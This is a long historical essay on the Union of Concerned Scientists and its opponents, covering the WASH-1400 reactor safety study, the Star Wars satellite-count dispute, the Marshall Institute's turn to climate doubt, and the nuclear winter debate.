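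Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led more than 50 people in the work. They used fault trees, diagrams that start with a failure and work backward through everything that could cause it. Analysts estimate the chance of each small failure and combine the estimates to get the chance of the large one. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the same maintenance crew also reassembles both pumps incorrectly 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. An analyst who overlooks a common cause like this can badly underestimate the risk.

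Hanauer, who recruited Rasmussen, had worried about the project from the start. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he asked, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. An earlier contractor had put the chance of a catastrophic accident as low as 1 in 10 million billion per year, but the AEC didn't believe it.

The August 1974 draft concluded that reactor accidents posed a negligible risk to the public. Ray told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The comparison was misleading because poker odds are known exactly, while Rasmussen's team had to estimate many of its numbers.

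That November, UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, answered with a report by Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at an aerospace company. According to Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, they claimed that the risk in the early 1980s would be over 400 times greater than the study predicted. MacKenzie said that the aerospace industry had already found the study's methods unreliable. Kendall and Moglewer also complained that the study's limitations and uncertainties had "dwindled and vanished" in summaries for the public. A physicist who worked on their report said that the AEC's analysts owed their "bread and butter" to nuclear power, but this argument was weak because it did not identify an error.

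The final study came out in October 1975, and UCS published a book-length critique in 1977. That year Representative Morris Udall held hearings on the study and asked for an independent group to correct its summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study.

The Lewis group reported in September 1978. It strongly endorsed the study's method and recommended that regulators use it. But it found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, handled earthquakes, fires and human error poorly, and assumed evacuations that were too successful, and that the executive summary claimed much more than the study could support. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using the study's absolute risk figures uncritically, but still said the study offered important insights. The *New York Times*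 headline, "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study," made this sound like a complete repudiation.

UCS had been right about the uncertainties and about the way officials used the study. But the Lewis group did not confirm that the risk was 400 times higher, because it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Evidence too weak to support Rasmussen's figure was probably too weak to support Kendall's as well.

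Two months later, on March 28, 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators did not realize from their instruments that the reactor was losing water. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks like this one mattered more than people had thought and that large pipe breaks mattered less. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, later called the study a "tour de force." The accident showed that UCS was right to take a meltdown seriously, but UCS and the AEC had spent much of the hearings arguing about large pipe breaks, a less important cause. The accident did not release a significant dose of radiation to the public, which also gave UCS's opponents some support.

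### The rival statements of 1975

While the study was still in draft, each side collected signatures. In January 1975 Hans Bethe, the physicist whose work on detecting nuclear tests had influenced Eisenhower, organized a statement in favor of nuclear power. About thirty prominent scientists signed it, including around ten Nobel laureates. They saw no reasonable alternative to using more nuclear power and expected that engineers could solve its safety problems. In August, on the thirtieth anniversary of Hiroshima, UCS released a declaration with more than 2,000 signatures. It called for drastically reducing construction of new plants until there was better evidence on safety and waste.

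Neither count is strong evidence of what scientists as a whole believed. The United States had hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers, so 2,000 was less than 1 percent of them. Bethe's signers were more eminent on average, but a Nobel Prize in physics doesn't make someone an expert in emergency cooling. A poll of reactor safety specialists would have been more informative than either list.

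The two groups also disagreed about which mistake would be worse. Bethe's signers, writing soon after the Arab oil embargo, were more afraid of running short of energy, while the UCS signers were more afraid of building hundreds of reactors and then discovering a serious defect. Scientists could agree on every number in WASH-1400 and still sign different statements, much as Douglas's pathologists could read the same slide differently if they feared different errors. They could still agree on other subjects, and in 1984 Bethe joined Kendall and Gottfried in arguing against space-based missile defense.

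Critics also questioned UCS's right to its name. EBSCO reports that only about 20 percent of its more than 100,000 members were physical scientists, and that many of the others came from the social sciences and humanities. Kendall replied that UCS was careful to make clear who its supporters were and circulated its statements among scientists before publishing them. That seems an adequate defense of a particular report, which readers can judge by its authors and evidence. It is less convincing when UCS cites the size of its membership, since the public may well assume that those members are scientists.

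### Safer reactors or no reactors?

UCS has usually asked for safer nuclear power, while many of its allies have opposed nuclear power altogether. In 1971 some opponents demanded that the AEC shut down all eleven operating plants. UCS asked the AEC to stop issuing new operating licenses until it had resolved the cooling problem, and to have an independent group assess the plants already running.

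In practice, it could be hard to tell UCS's demand for better safety evidence from a demand to abolish nuclear power. When Kendall and Ford said in 1973 that there was no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors, they were objecting to nearly every plant that American utilities wanted to build. The evidence they asked for would have taken years to get. An abolitionist could support UCS in the meantime, and a utility executive could reasonably suspect that UCS would never be satisfied. But UCS did leave open the possibility that better evidence would change its position.

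The group later took on a more permanent role in monitoring reactor safety. In 1996 it hired David Lochbaum, an engineer who told a Senate subcommittee in his *Testimony on Nuclear Power* that he had spent more than 17 years in the industry. That experience made it hard to dismiss him as an instant expert. When UCS criticized the risk studies of individual plants in a 2000 report, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, reviewed the report and met with a UCS representative.

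UCS also continued to look for dissent inside the government. Shortly after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it released internal NRC documents it had requested a month before the accident. According to Common Dreams (2011), the documents indicated that some NRC technical staff doubted key safety measures that officials had been describing to the public with confidence.

Climate change gave UCS a reason to want some reactors to stay open. In a 2018 report, it warned that more than a third of American nuclear plants were unprofitable or due to close, and that natural gas would probably replace much of their electricity and raise carbon emissions. UCS favored a carbon price or a low-carbon electricity standard, and would also support temporary financial help for struggling plants that met safety standards. Abolitionists could not accept this position, but it was consistent with UCS's view since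 1971 that reactors should be judged by their safety.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has been much less supportive of new plants. When the Biden administration announced a plan in 2024 to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, the organization objected that the plan neglected safety and included no new way to pay for the reactors, which together could cost $1 trillion or more.

Since 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) has mostly been defending the independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In January 2026, its *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) criticized the Department of Energy for secretly cutting hundreds of pages of requirements for experimental reactors. In April, UCS's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected to an NRC decision to phase out its own plant security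 inspections, which include a simulated terrorist attack on every operating plant every three years. Edwin Lyman, the physicist who directs UCS's work on nuclear safety, returned to the subject in September with *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026).

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its reactor licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the agency's most consequential in a generation. Supporters of nuclear power have long complained that the NRC is too cautious, and some of its requirements may well cost more than they are worth. But UCS and others worry about who makes the decisions. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* quotes an Energy Department official who told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." More than 400 people have left the agency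 since President Trump returned to office, and many longtime promoters of nuclear power fear that recklessness could discredit the industry.

UCS has also objected to an NRC permit for four small reactors next to a Dow chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. UCS's *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* focuses on the reactors' lack of a conventional containment building. Developers of this kind of reactor reply that ceramic coatings on the fuel particles keep the radioactivity in. If they are right, the building may be unnecessary, but as with emergency cooling in 1971, the public would be relying on engineers' predictions of how the fuel will behave in an accident.

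## Why did other scientists organize against the Union of Concerned Scientists?

In 1984 three physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington, largely to defend President Reagan's missile defense program against the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). Robert Jastrow had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, Frederick Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and William Nierenberg directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. They became the best-known American counter-experts, meaning credentialed scientists who organize to dispute what other scientists tell the public. Five years later they took up climate change, the issue people now mostly remember them for.

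### The case against missile defense

In a speech on March 23, 1983, Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars." The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its engines burn brightly and it still carries all its warheads (as many as ten). After that, it can release the warheads among many balloon decoys.

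Jastrow and the UCS scientists argued about the plan in *Commentary* magazine, and their exchange is in a White House aide's file at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)*. Jastrow explained that SDI would have several layers. If each of three layers stopped 80 percent of what reached it, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, would get through. But if the Soviets fired 8,000 warheads, 64 would still arrive. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, as WASH-1400 sometimes had to assume about emergency pumps. If the boost-phase layer failed badly, the later layers would face far more warheads and decoys than their designers had planned for.

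UCS published its report in March 1984. The panel included Hans Bethe, Henry Kendall, Kurt Gottfried, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the IBM physicist Richard Garwin. Bethe, Garwin and Kendall together had more than eighty years of experience with military systems. The panel concluded that an effective defense of the whole country was "unattainable." Satellites carrying lasers would be fragile and easy to attack. The Soviets could build "fast-burn" boosters that finished burning in about 50 seconds, before some of the proposed weapons could reach them, and could add missiles and decoys for much less than the United States would have to spend to stop them.

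The panel also argued, as American scientists had argued to their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s, that missile defenses give both sides a reason to strike first.

Edward Teller, who strongly supported SDI, had himself said that space-based lasers would be terribly expensive and that an enemy could destroy them before attacking. He preferred weapons that would "pop up" into space on warning of an attack.

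### How many satellites?

The UCS report estimated that the defense would need 2,400 laser satellites. Jastrow checked this with a map of the northern hemisphere, a pin and a sheet of celluloid that he rotated to imitate the turning earth. He got about 200. Weapons scientists then told him that computer studies at the Livermore laboratory had found that 90 would be enough. At a billion dollars or more per satellite, 2,400 satellites would cost trillions of dollars, while 90 would cost roughly a hundred billion.

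The estimates vary so much because a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of range of Soviet missiles. Suppose the Soviets launch *M* missiles at once, each satellite needs *t* seconds to aim at and destroy a missile, satellites have *T* seconds to shoot during the boost phase, and a fraction *f* of the fleet is in range. The fleet then needs about (*M* × *t*) / (*T* × *f*) satellites.

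Suppose the Soviets launch 1,400 missiles, a laser needs 1.5 seconds to destroy each one, each satellite can shoot for 150 seconds, and a tenth of the fleet is in range. Each satellite can destroy 100 missiles, so 14 must be in range and the fleet needs 140. If the Soviets cut the shooting time to 40 seconds, the fleet needs 525. If the shooting time stays at 150 seconds but the laser takes an extra 3 seconds to swing from one target to the next, the fleet needs 420.

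According to Jastrow's footnotes, UCS made two mistakes. It treated the Soviet missiles as if they were all in one spot, but they stretched along an arc of about 5,000 miles, so more satellites would have had targets within reach. Correcting this lowered the estimate to 800 satellites. UCS also overlooked how much faster closer satellites could destroy missiles. A laser's spot widens with distance, so at half the distance the light is four times as intense and burns through a missile in about a quarter of the time. The next estimate was 300, and by Jastrow's account a later analysis by Garwin gave 162.

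UCS admitted that its figure of 2,400 was wrong, as was its estimate that one particle-beam weapon would weigh 40,000 tons. Jastrow put the weight at 25 tons, but UCS replied that this covered only the accelerator and left out the much heavier magnets for widening and aiming the beam.

The two sides also disagreed about what would happen if the Soviets built more missiles. Jastrow cited a "square-root law" from the Los Alamos laboratory, under which four times as many missiles would require only twice as many satellites. The reasoning is that if missiles are spread evenly over a huge area, doubling the fleet of satellites doubles the number of lasers and also puts each laser closer to its targets. The square of the typical distance falls by half, so each laser works twice as fast and the fleet can destroy four times as many missiles.

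But if the new missiles are all in one place, extra satellites are on average no closer to them, and the fleet has to grow in proportion to the missiles. It also has to grow in proportion if the satellites spend most of their time re-aiming. Ashton Carter, a physicist who had written a report on SDI for Congress and later became secretary of defense, answered that the fleet would grow more nearly in proportion to the missiles. Jastrow pointed to Livermore figures in which doubling the silos from 1,400 to 2,800 raised the fleet only from 60 to 90, which is much closer to the square-root rule than to the proportional one. Both rules follow from their assumptions, and which one applied depended on where the Soviets would put the new missiles.

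UCS assumed the Soviets would cluster 3,000 small fast-burn missiles together. It calculated that the Soviets would spend $50 billion on the missiles and the United States would spend about $1 trillion on defense, twenty times as much. Jastrow thought clustering would ruin a surprise attack and that the Soviets would not have fast-burn boosters until the next century. He put the Soviet cost at $400 billion to $1 trillion and the American cost at about $100 billion, a quarter of the Soviet cost or less. With so much room for disagreement, neither ratio was a good basis for policy.

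Jastrow's most damaging observation was that all of UCS's errors made SDI look worse. He suggested that physicists check a result less carefully when it agrees with what they already believe, but he did not accuse the panel of lying. His suggestion seems a plausible explanation for how such eminent people published a number more than twenty times too high. UCS answered that it had also made assumptions generous to SDI, such as lasers that never missed and took no time to re-aim. This is a fair defense of the report as a whole, but it doesn't explain the two mistakes.

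His charge that UCS had hidden its corrections is weaker. Garwin corrected both numbers before a Senate committee five weeks after the report came out. Garwin's wording was mild, but Donald Kerr, the director of Los Alamos, described the same errors at the same hearing. Kerr also said that UCS had "done a service to the country" by raising the issues. Still, months later the magazine *Science 84* reported that the defense needed 2,400 stations.

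UCS was probably right that the errors hardly affected its overall case, which depended on countermeasures and the weakness of satellites. But as in 1971, when it said emergency cooling was "likely to fail," UCS had published a more definite claim than it needed, which its opponents could attack instead of the main argument.

Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist at Livermore, wrote that critics kept repeating in public arguments that his colleagues had refuted in secret meetings. He may have been sincere, but readers of *Commentary* without a security clearance could not check his claim. He was defending the X-ray laser, a weapon powered by a nuclear explosion and meant to be launched into space once an attack was detected. The United States never deployed it.

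### The appeal and the campus pledge

In 1985 UCS began a public campaign with an appeal signed by more than 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences, including 54 Nobel laureates. The signers asked the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate a ban on testing and deploying weapons in space, and to stop testing antisatellite weapons in the meantime. Garwin said in the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* that there was "not a shred of scientific evidence" that SDI could be effective.

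Professors at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a separate protest. SDI officials had been recruiting on campuses and calling the response overwhelming, so the professors circulated a pledge to neither seek nor accept SDI money. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, a supporter's account, reports nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60 percent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reports more than 500 signers in Britain.

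The pledge, which *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen 2018) reprints in full, gives several kinds of reasons. Its signers stated that a reliable defense of the population "is not technically feasible," which physicists and engineers were well placed to judge. They also predicted that a more limited system would speed up the arms race and endanger treaties, subjects on which they had less expertise. They warned that SDI money would bring secrecy to campuses, and argued that anyone who took the money would lend a university's good name to the program and help it in Congress, whatever their own view of it.

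In *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton, who studies technical expertise, treats the boycott as a social movement whose members repeatedly crossed the boundary between science and politics. In her view, the way they chose to speak advanced their challenge to military research at universities but also constrained them, because it kept their identity as scientists in line with existing institutions. The boycott's text seems to support this. The signers threatened to withhold their labor, as a union might, but they spoke as "working scientists and engineers" and put the technical claim near the beginning.

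The pledge was at least open about its politics, so Pielke's complaint about stealth advocacy hardly applies. Jack Ruina was deeply worried about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues over their research. A young physicist in a department where most of the senior professors had signed might well have felt such pressure.

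A Cornell poll of Academy members in relevant fields was better evidence of expert opinion than any of these lists. In that poll, 78 percent strongly doubted SDI could be made "survivable and cost effective." Kogut reports that 98 percent, apparently in the same poll, thought SDI could not effectively protect the population if the Soviets tried to overwhelm it. These results were close to a consensus against the goal Reagan had announced, but they did not show that SDI research was useless for more limited purposes, such as defending missile silos.

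Some scientists organized against the Union of Concerned Scientists. After a Washington seminar in November 1985, a group of scientists and others signed a statement that called defense "morally preferable" to the existing standoff and supported research into whether it could work.

### The American Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society (APS), a professional society, approached the question more cautiously. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the society's council approved a study in November 1983 of lasers and particle beams, with encouragement from the Pentagon. The study group had access to classified information, and several members worked at weapons laboratories. When the group submitted its draft in September 1986, SDI's managers judged about half of it secret. The society released the report on April 23, 1987, after months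 of rewriting and negotiation.

*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and fourteen colleagues, found too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible. It estimated that getting enough would take "a decade or more of intensive research". Most of the crucial parts had to improve by several powers of ten. Chemical lasers, for example, had exceeded 200 kilowatts with an acceptable beam but needed to be at least a hundred times as powerful. The report did not cover cost, arms control or strategic stability.

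The satellite estimates that Jastrow compared all assumed lasers of 20 or 25 million watts. Nobody yet knew how to build such a laser during the months that he and UCS argued about how many would be needed.

The study group behaved much like Pielke's science arbiter, but its critics still treated it as a participant in the political fight. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, thought this almost inevitable. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* conceded that the panel had done a "respectable job" of outlining the scientific problems, but accused it of venturing beyond science and failing to justify its ten-year estimate. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos disputed the study on ten technical points, and the two chairmen answered each in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. That spring the APS council advised against an early commitment to deploying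 any part of SDI, so the critics had some reason to see the society as more than an arbiter.

### The Marshall Institute and equal time

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the institute's campaign for SDI in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history of scientists who disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate. The institute made its case to journalists and congressional staff. When stations planned to show SDI's critics, it demanded airtime for SDI's supporters under the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule that required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues.

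Oreskes and Conway object that equal time suits political opinions but misleads people about scientific questions on which most experts agree. Demanding equal time was more reasonable for SDI than it later was for climate, because much of the SDI debate was about what the Soviets would do and which risks were worth taking. But a broadcaster could have presented both sides of that debate and still reported that most relevant experts doubted the shield would work.

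### From missiles to climate

In 1989 the three founders published *Global Warming: What Does the Science Tell Us?*, which argued that the sun was a likelier cause of warming than carbon dioxide because much of the century's warming had come before 1940, when people had emitted relatively little of the gas. They presented their findings to the George H. W. Bush White House. The sun's role was a legitimate question, but Oreskes and Conway found that the institute had reproduced only the part of a figure by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen that compared temperatures with the effect of carbon dioxide alone. It left out the part that also included volcanoes and the sun, which matched temperatures better. Satellite measurements have since shown no upward trend in the sun's output that could explain the warming of recent decades.

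In June 1996, Seitz attacked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in the *Wall Street Journal*, writing that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process." The IPCC's new report had found a "discernible human influence" on climate. Seitz objected that somebody had changed the chapter behind this finding after scientists had accepted it, removing several statements of doubt. The chapter had changed, but its lead author, Ben Santer, and about forty colleagues replied that he had revised it in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as the IPCC's rules required, and that it still discussed the uncertainties at length. Seitz, who had not taken part in writing the report, could fairly have asked the IPCC to explain its procedure before accusing people of corruption.

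In 1998 Seitz signed the cover letter for the Oregon petition. Arthur Robinson, a chemist who ran a small institute in rural Oregon, organized the petition. It urged the government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and said there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. Its organizers mailed it with an article laid out to look like one from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Seitz's letter mentioned that he had been president of the Academy. The Academy's council responded that it had nothing to do with the petition and that the article had not appeared in any peer-reviewed journal.

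More than 15,000 people signed the petition within a few years, and the total later passed 31,000. Signers needed only a bachelor's degree in a scientific field, so the list is weak evidence of what climate scientists believed. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the about 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field. It identified 26 of them, and 11 said they still agreed with the petition.

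It was awkward for UCS to complain about mass petitions because it had used one itself against nuclear power in 1975. The Oregon petition was worse mainly because its packaging wrongly suggested that the Academy had endorsed it.

### Money, and the limits of hostile profiles

Many profiles of the Marshall Institute come from its opponents. *Smoke, Mirrors and Hot Air*, a 2007 UCS report, described it as part of a network of groups that ExxonMobil used to spread doubt about climate science, and counted $630,000 in grants from the company between 1998 and 2005. The grants were real, and William O'Keefe, who became the Marshall Institute's chief executive, had been a senior official of the American Petroleum Institute. These ties to the oil industry are relevant when reading the Marshall Institute's later work on climate.

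But the money does not explain how the institute began. Its early support came mainly from conservative foundations. Jastrow's 1984 article is about orbits and particle beams, in which oil companies had no obvious interest, and it suggests he sincerely thought UCS had miscalculated. Seitz's connections were also more varied than the profiles suggest. He had advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on research grants since the late 1970s, which is a reason to doubt his neutrality in judging scientific evidence. But a 1986 letterhead in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative V (4 of 6)* lists him as a trustee of the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, one of the groups Moore studied. That organization had just held a symposium where officials and critics debated SDI.

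The Marshall Institute closed in 2015. Several people associated with it, including O'Keefe and the physicist William Happer, founded the CO2 Coalition, which argues that more carbon dioxide is good for the world.

### What drove the founders?

Oreskes and Conway think Cold War politics motivated the founders. The founders had helped build American weapons, hated communism and came to see environmental regulation as a step toward socialism. This would explain why some of the same men disputed the science on such different subjects, and why their doubts nearly always favored less regulation. In the 1980s they also attacked nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet.

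The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen gives more weight to status in *Experiences of Modernity in the Greenhouse* (2008). The three men belonged to a generation of physicists whom presidents had consulted and the public had admired. From the 1960s, activists questioned the benefits of the physicists' work, and environmental scientists and computer modelers took over some of their influence. Lahsen sees the three men's attacks on climate science partly as an attempt to defend the position they had lost.

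Her account helps to explain their contempt for climate models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, another member of the UCS panel, were also physicists of the wartime generation and they joined UCS's campaign. Political belief is the obvious candidate to explain the difference, but anticommunism isn't sufficient either, since many anticommunist scientists accepted the evidence on climate.

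Nierenberg's defenders dispute part of the case against him. He chaired the committee that produced the Academy's 1983 report *Changing Climate*, and Oreskes, Conway and a colleague accused him of playing down the danger in a way that suited the Reagan administration. His son Nicolas Nierenberg, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, examined the committee's records in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010) and argued that the report's conclusions matched the scientific consensus of the time and that the whole committee supported them. Nicolas is not a neutral historian of his father's work, but a committee's report is weak evidence of its chairman's private motives. The defense applies less to the 1989 report, which Nierenberg wrote with two political allies.

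### Did UCS cause the opposition?

UCS probably influenced when the institute began and what it did first. Jastrow wrote his article to rebut the UCS report, and the institute's early demands for airtime were a response to UCS's publicity. The satellite error also made the report much easier to attack. Jastrow would have had less to criticize if UCS had given a range of estimates and shown how it depended on the boosters' burn time and the speed of re-aiming.

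Scientists disagreed about these issues long before UCS was founded in 1969. Teller had debated Pauling over fallout in 1958, and physicists had been divided over the Soviet threat since the hydrogen bomb. SDI would also have had capable defenders without any provocation from UCS, because scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos were working on it.

The later targets are stronger evidence that advocacy was not the main cause. SDI's supporters attacked the APS study, which had taken no position on whether to build the system. Seitz used harsher language about the IPCC, whose rules require neutrality on policy, than Jastrow had used about UCS. Like UCS, the APS and the IPCC had reported findings that hindered something the critics wanted or supported something they feared.

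## When have expert caution and campaigners' urgency pulled apart?

The Marshall Institute's founders were sometimes right about the scientists they attacked. They disputed forecasts of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, and later studies did predict less severe cooling than the most frightening forecasts. Critics have also accused climate scientists of exaggerating, but some official climate projections, notably for sea level, turned out too low. Campaigners who use such findings have a different problem because they need a short message.

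### Nuclear winter

Part of the theory came from observations of Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached the planet in late 1971, a dust storm covered it. Sagan (1983) explains in *Nuclear Winter* that the dust absorbed sunlight, warming the upper air and leaving the surface much colder than usual. He and two NASA colleagues applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated cooling close to what had been measured. In 1982, according to *Physics Today*, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a nuclear war burned a million square kilometers of forest. They suggested that burning cities might produce even more smoke.

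Soot is dark, so it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which can lift the soot higher. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that gets above the weather can stay there for years. As a rough guide, the fraction of direct sunlight that gets through smoke is *e*^(−*τ*), where *τ* is the optical depth, which is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. An optical depth of 0.5 lets through 61 percent of the light, 2 lets through 14 percent, and 4 lets through 2 percent. Four times as much smoke can therefore turn a hazy day into a dark one. But once smoke blocks nearly all the light, adding more makes little difference, so in principle a small war that burned enough cities could be almost as bad as a large one.

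Sagan and four colleagues, led by Richard Turco, modeled several dozen possible wars in a study known by their initials as TTAPS. In the baseline case, the two sides set off 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the yield on urban or industrial targets. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan 1983) gives the assumptions about fires. In 12,000 square kilometers of inner cities, 10 grams of material would burn on every square centimeter, and 1.1 percent of it would become smoke. In 230,000 square kilometers of suburbs, 1.5 grams would burn on every square centimeter, and 3.6 percent would become smoke. That works out to about 13 million tons of smoke from inner cities and 124 million from suburbs. Sagan thought severe effects would begin at about 100 million tons.

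The most surprising claim concerned a war of only 100 megatons, with 1,000 fairly small warheads exploding over 100 cities. Sagan told readers of *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, that the cold and dark would be "almost as severe as in the 5000 megaton case." The article did not mention that the model assumed 3.3 percent of the burned material would become smoke in this war, three times the baseline figure of 1.1 percent for inner cities. At the baseline figure, a war would have to burn about 91,000 square kilometers of inner cities to produce 100 million tons of smoke, instead of about 30,000.

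The article also said inland temperatures would fall to minus 25 degrees Celsius in the baseline case. The abstract of the scientific paper, *Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions*, gives a range of minus 15 to minus 25 for many wars of several thousand megatons, so *Parade* readers saw only the coldest figure in that range.

The model was one-dimensional, so it followed smoke and dust up and down but not sideways. Preliminary estimates suggested that winds would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, so a drop of 40 degrees might be closer to 30. Sagan reported this in *Foreign Affairs* but left the correction out of his later discussion to provide "a small margin of safety." He also left out effects that could make the cold last longer, so he was not choosing the worst assumption every time. Still, a margin of safety makes more sense in a bridge than in a forecast,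 because an author whose forecast is more severe than the best estimate can lose credibility when somebody improves the model.

Sagan thought carefully about the choice. Scientists had underestimated the fallout from the Bravo test and had missed the damage that large explosions do to the ozone layer. With billions of lives at stake, he asked, "where does conservatism lie"? His reasoning is close to Douglas's argument that scientists must consider which error would do more harm. But scientists can act on that concern by telling people to take a small chance of disaster seriously, without raising their estimate of that chance.

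### Publicity before publication

*Parade* published the article on October 30, 1983, and a two-day conference in Washington began the next day. *Science* did not publish the TTAPS paper until December 23, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* notes. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, reports that the organizers had hired a public relations agency for the campaign in April.

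They had also held a meeting that April at which almost 100 scientists discussed the findings, so Sagan did not skip review altogether. But for nearly eight weeks, outsiders heard about freezing darkness and could not yet read the published paper. Sagan wrote that a National Academy of Sciences panel had come to similar conclusions, but the panel's report put much of its emphasis on how uncertain the amount of smoke was.

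Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear winter findings led to "one apparently inescapable conclusion," that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. The size of the cuts therefore depended on a threshold that he called "very rough." He had a strong case for cuts even without that threshold, since he cited a World Health Organization estimate that a major war would kill 1.1 billion people outright.

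### What held up

In 1986 the climate scientists Thompson and Schneider argued in *Nuclear winter reappraised* that the outcome would be considerably milder. That November, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, a paper in *Nature*, found that published estimates of the smoke were consistent with either comparatively minor or massive effects on climate.

In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Russell Seitz (1986; not the Marshall Institute's Frederick Seitz) treated nuclear winter theory as dead. He began by quoting Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. It was fair to hold Sagan to that standard, but Seitz went too far, because evidence that the cooling would be smaller did not show that there would be none.

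Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that large studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic for the whole planet. Research revived in 2007. Models of a war between India and Pakistan have found harmful global cooling, though not a nuclear winter. For a war between the United States and Russia, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have found that even today's smaller arsenals could cool the earth at least as much as the last ice age did. But scientists at the American weapons laboratories think severe effects are unlikely.

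Ross points out that the weapons laboratories benefit from an ambitious nuclear policy. That is a reason to check their work, but it does not show that the work is wrong. Sagan's side also had political aims. In *Nuclear winter*, Martin (1988) concluded that politics seemed to have influenced both the models' assumptions and the criticism of the models.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025) reviewed the evidence without running its own models. The committee found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles would allow. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. By Ross's account, the studies it reviewed mostly agree that large amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there. The most uncertain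 physical steps are the fires and what they emit. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble would burn.

Sagan's central claim has therefore held up conditionally: if enough soot rises high enough, the whole planet will cool, including countries that took no part in the war. The baseline temperature of minus 25 degrees has not held up, and his claim about 100 megatons has done poorly, although the work on India and Pakistan supports the weaker claim that a regional war could damage harvests far away.

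The harm done by the exaggeration is harder to judge. Edward Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer," but since the 1950s he had opposed scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons. A literature review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) found that uncertainties had undermined acceptance of the theory, but it attributed the government's loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, which would have happened regardless of Sagan's article in *Parade*.

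### Scientific reticence

The climate scientist James Hansen thought his colleagues were too cautious. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, argued that professional caution was keeping the public from hearing how much the sea might rise if the polar ice sheets broke up. Caution has its merits, he wrote, but "we may rue reticence" if it locks in future disasters. He said he had seen what happens to people who speak up. According to Hansen (2007), in *Climate Catastrophe*, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, and specifically criticized that paper.

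Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Climate change prediction* that scientists err "on the side of least drama," meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. If so, their errors would more often be underestimates than overestimates.

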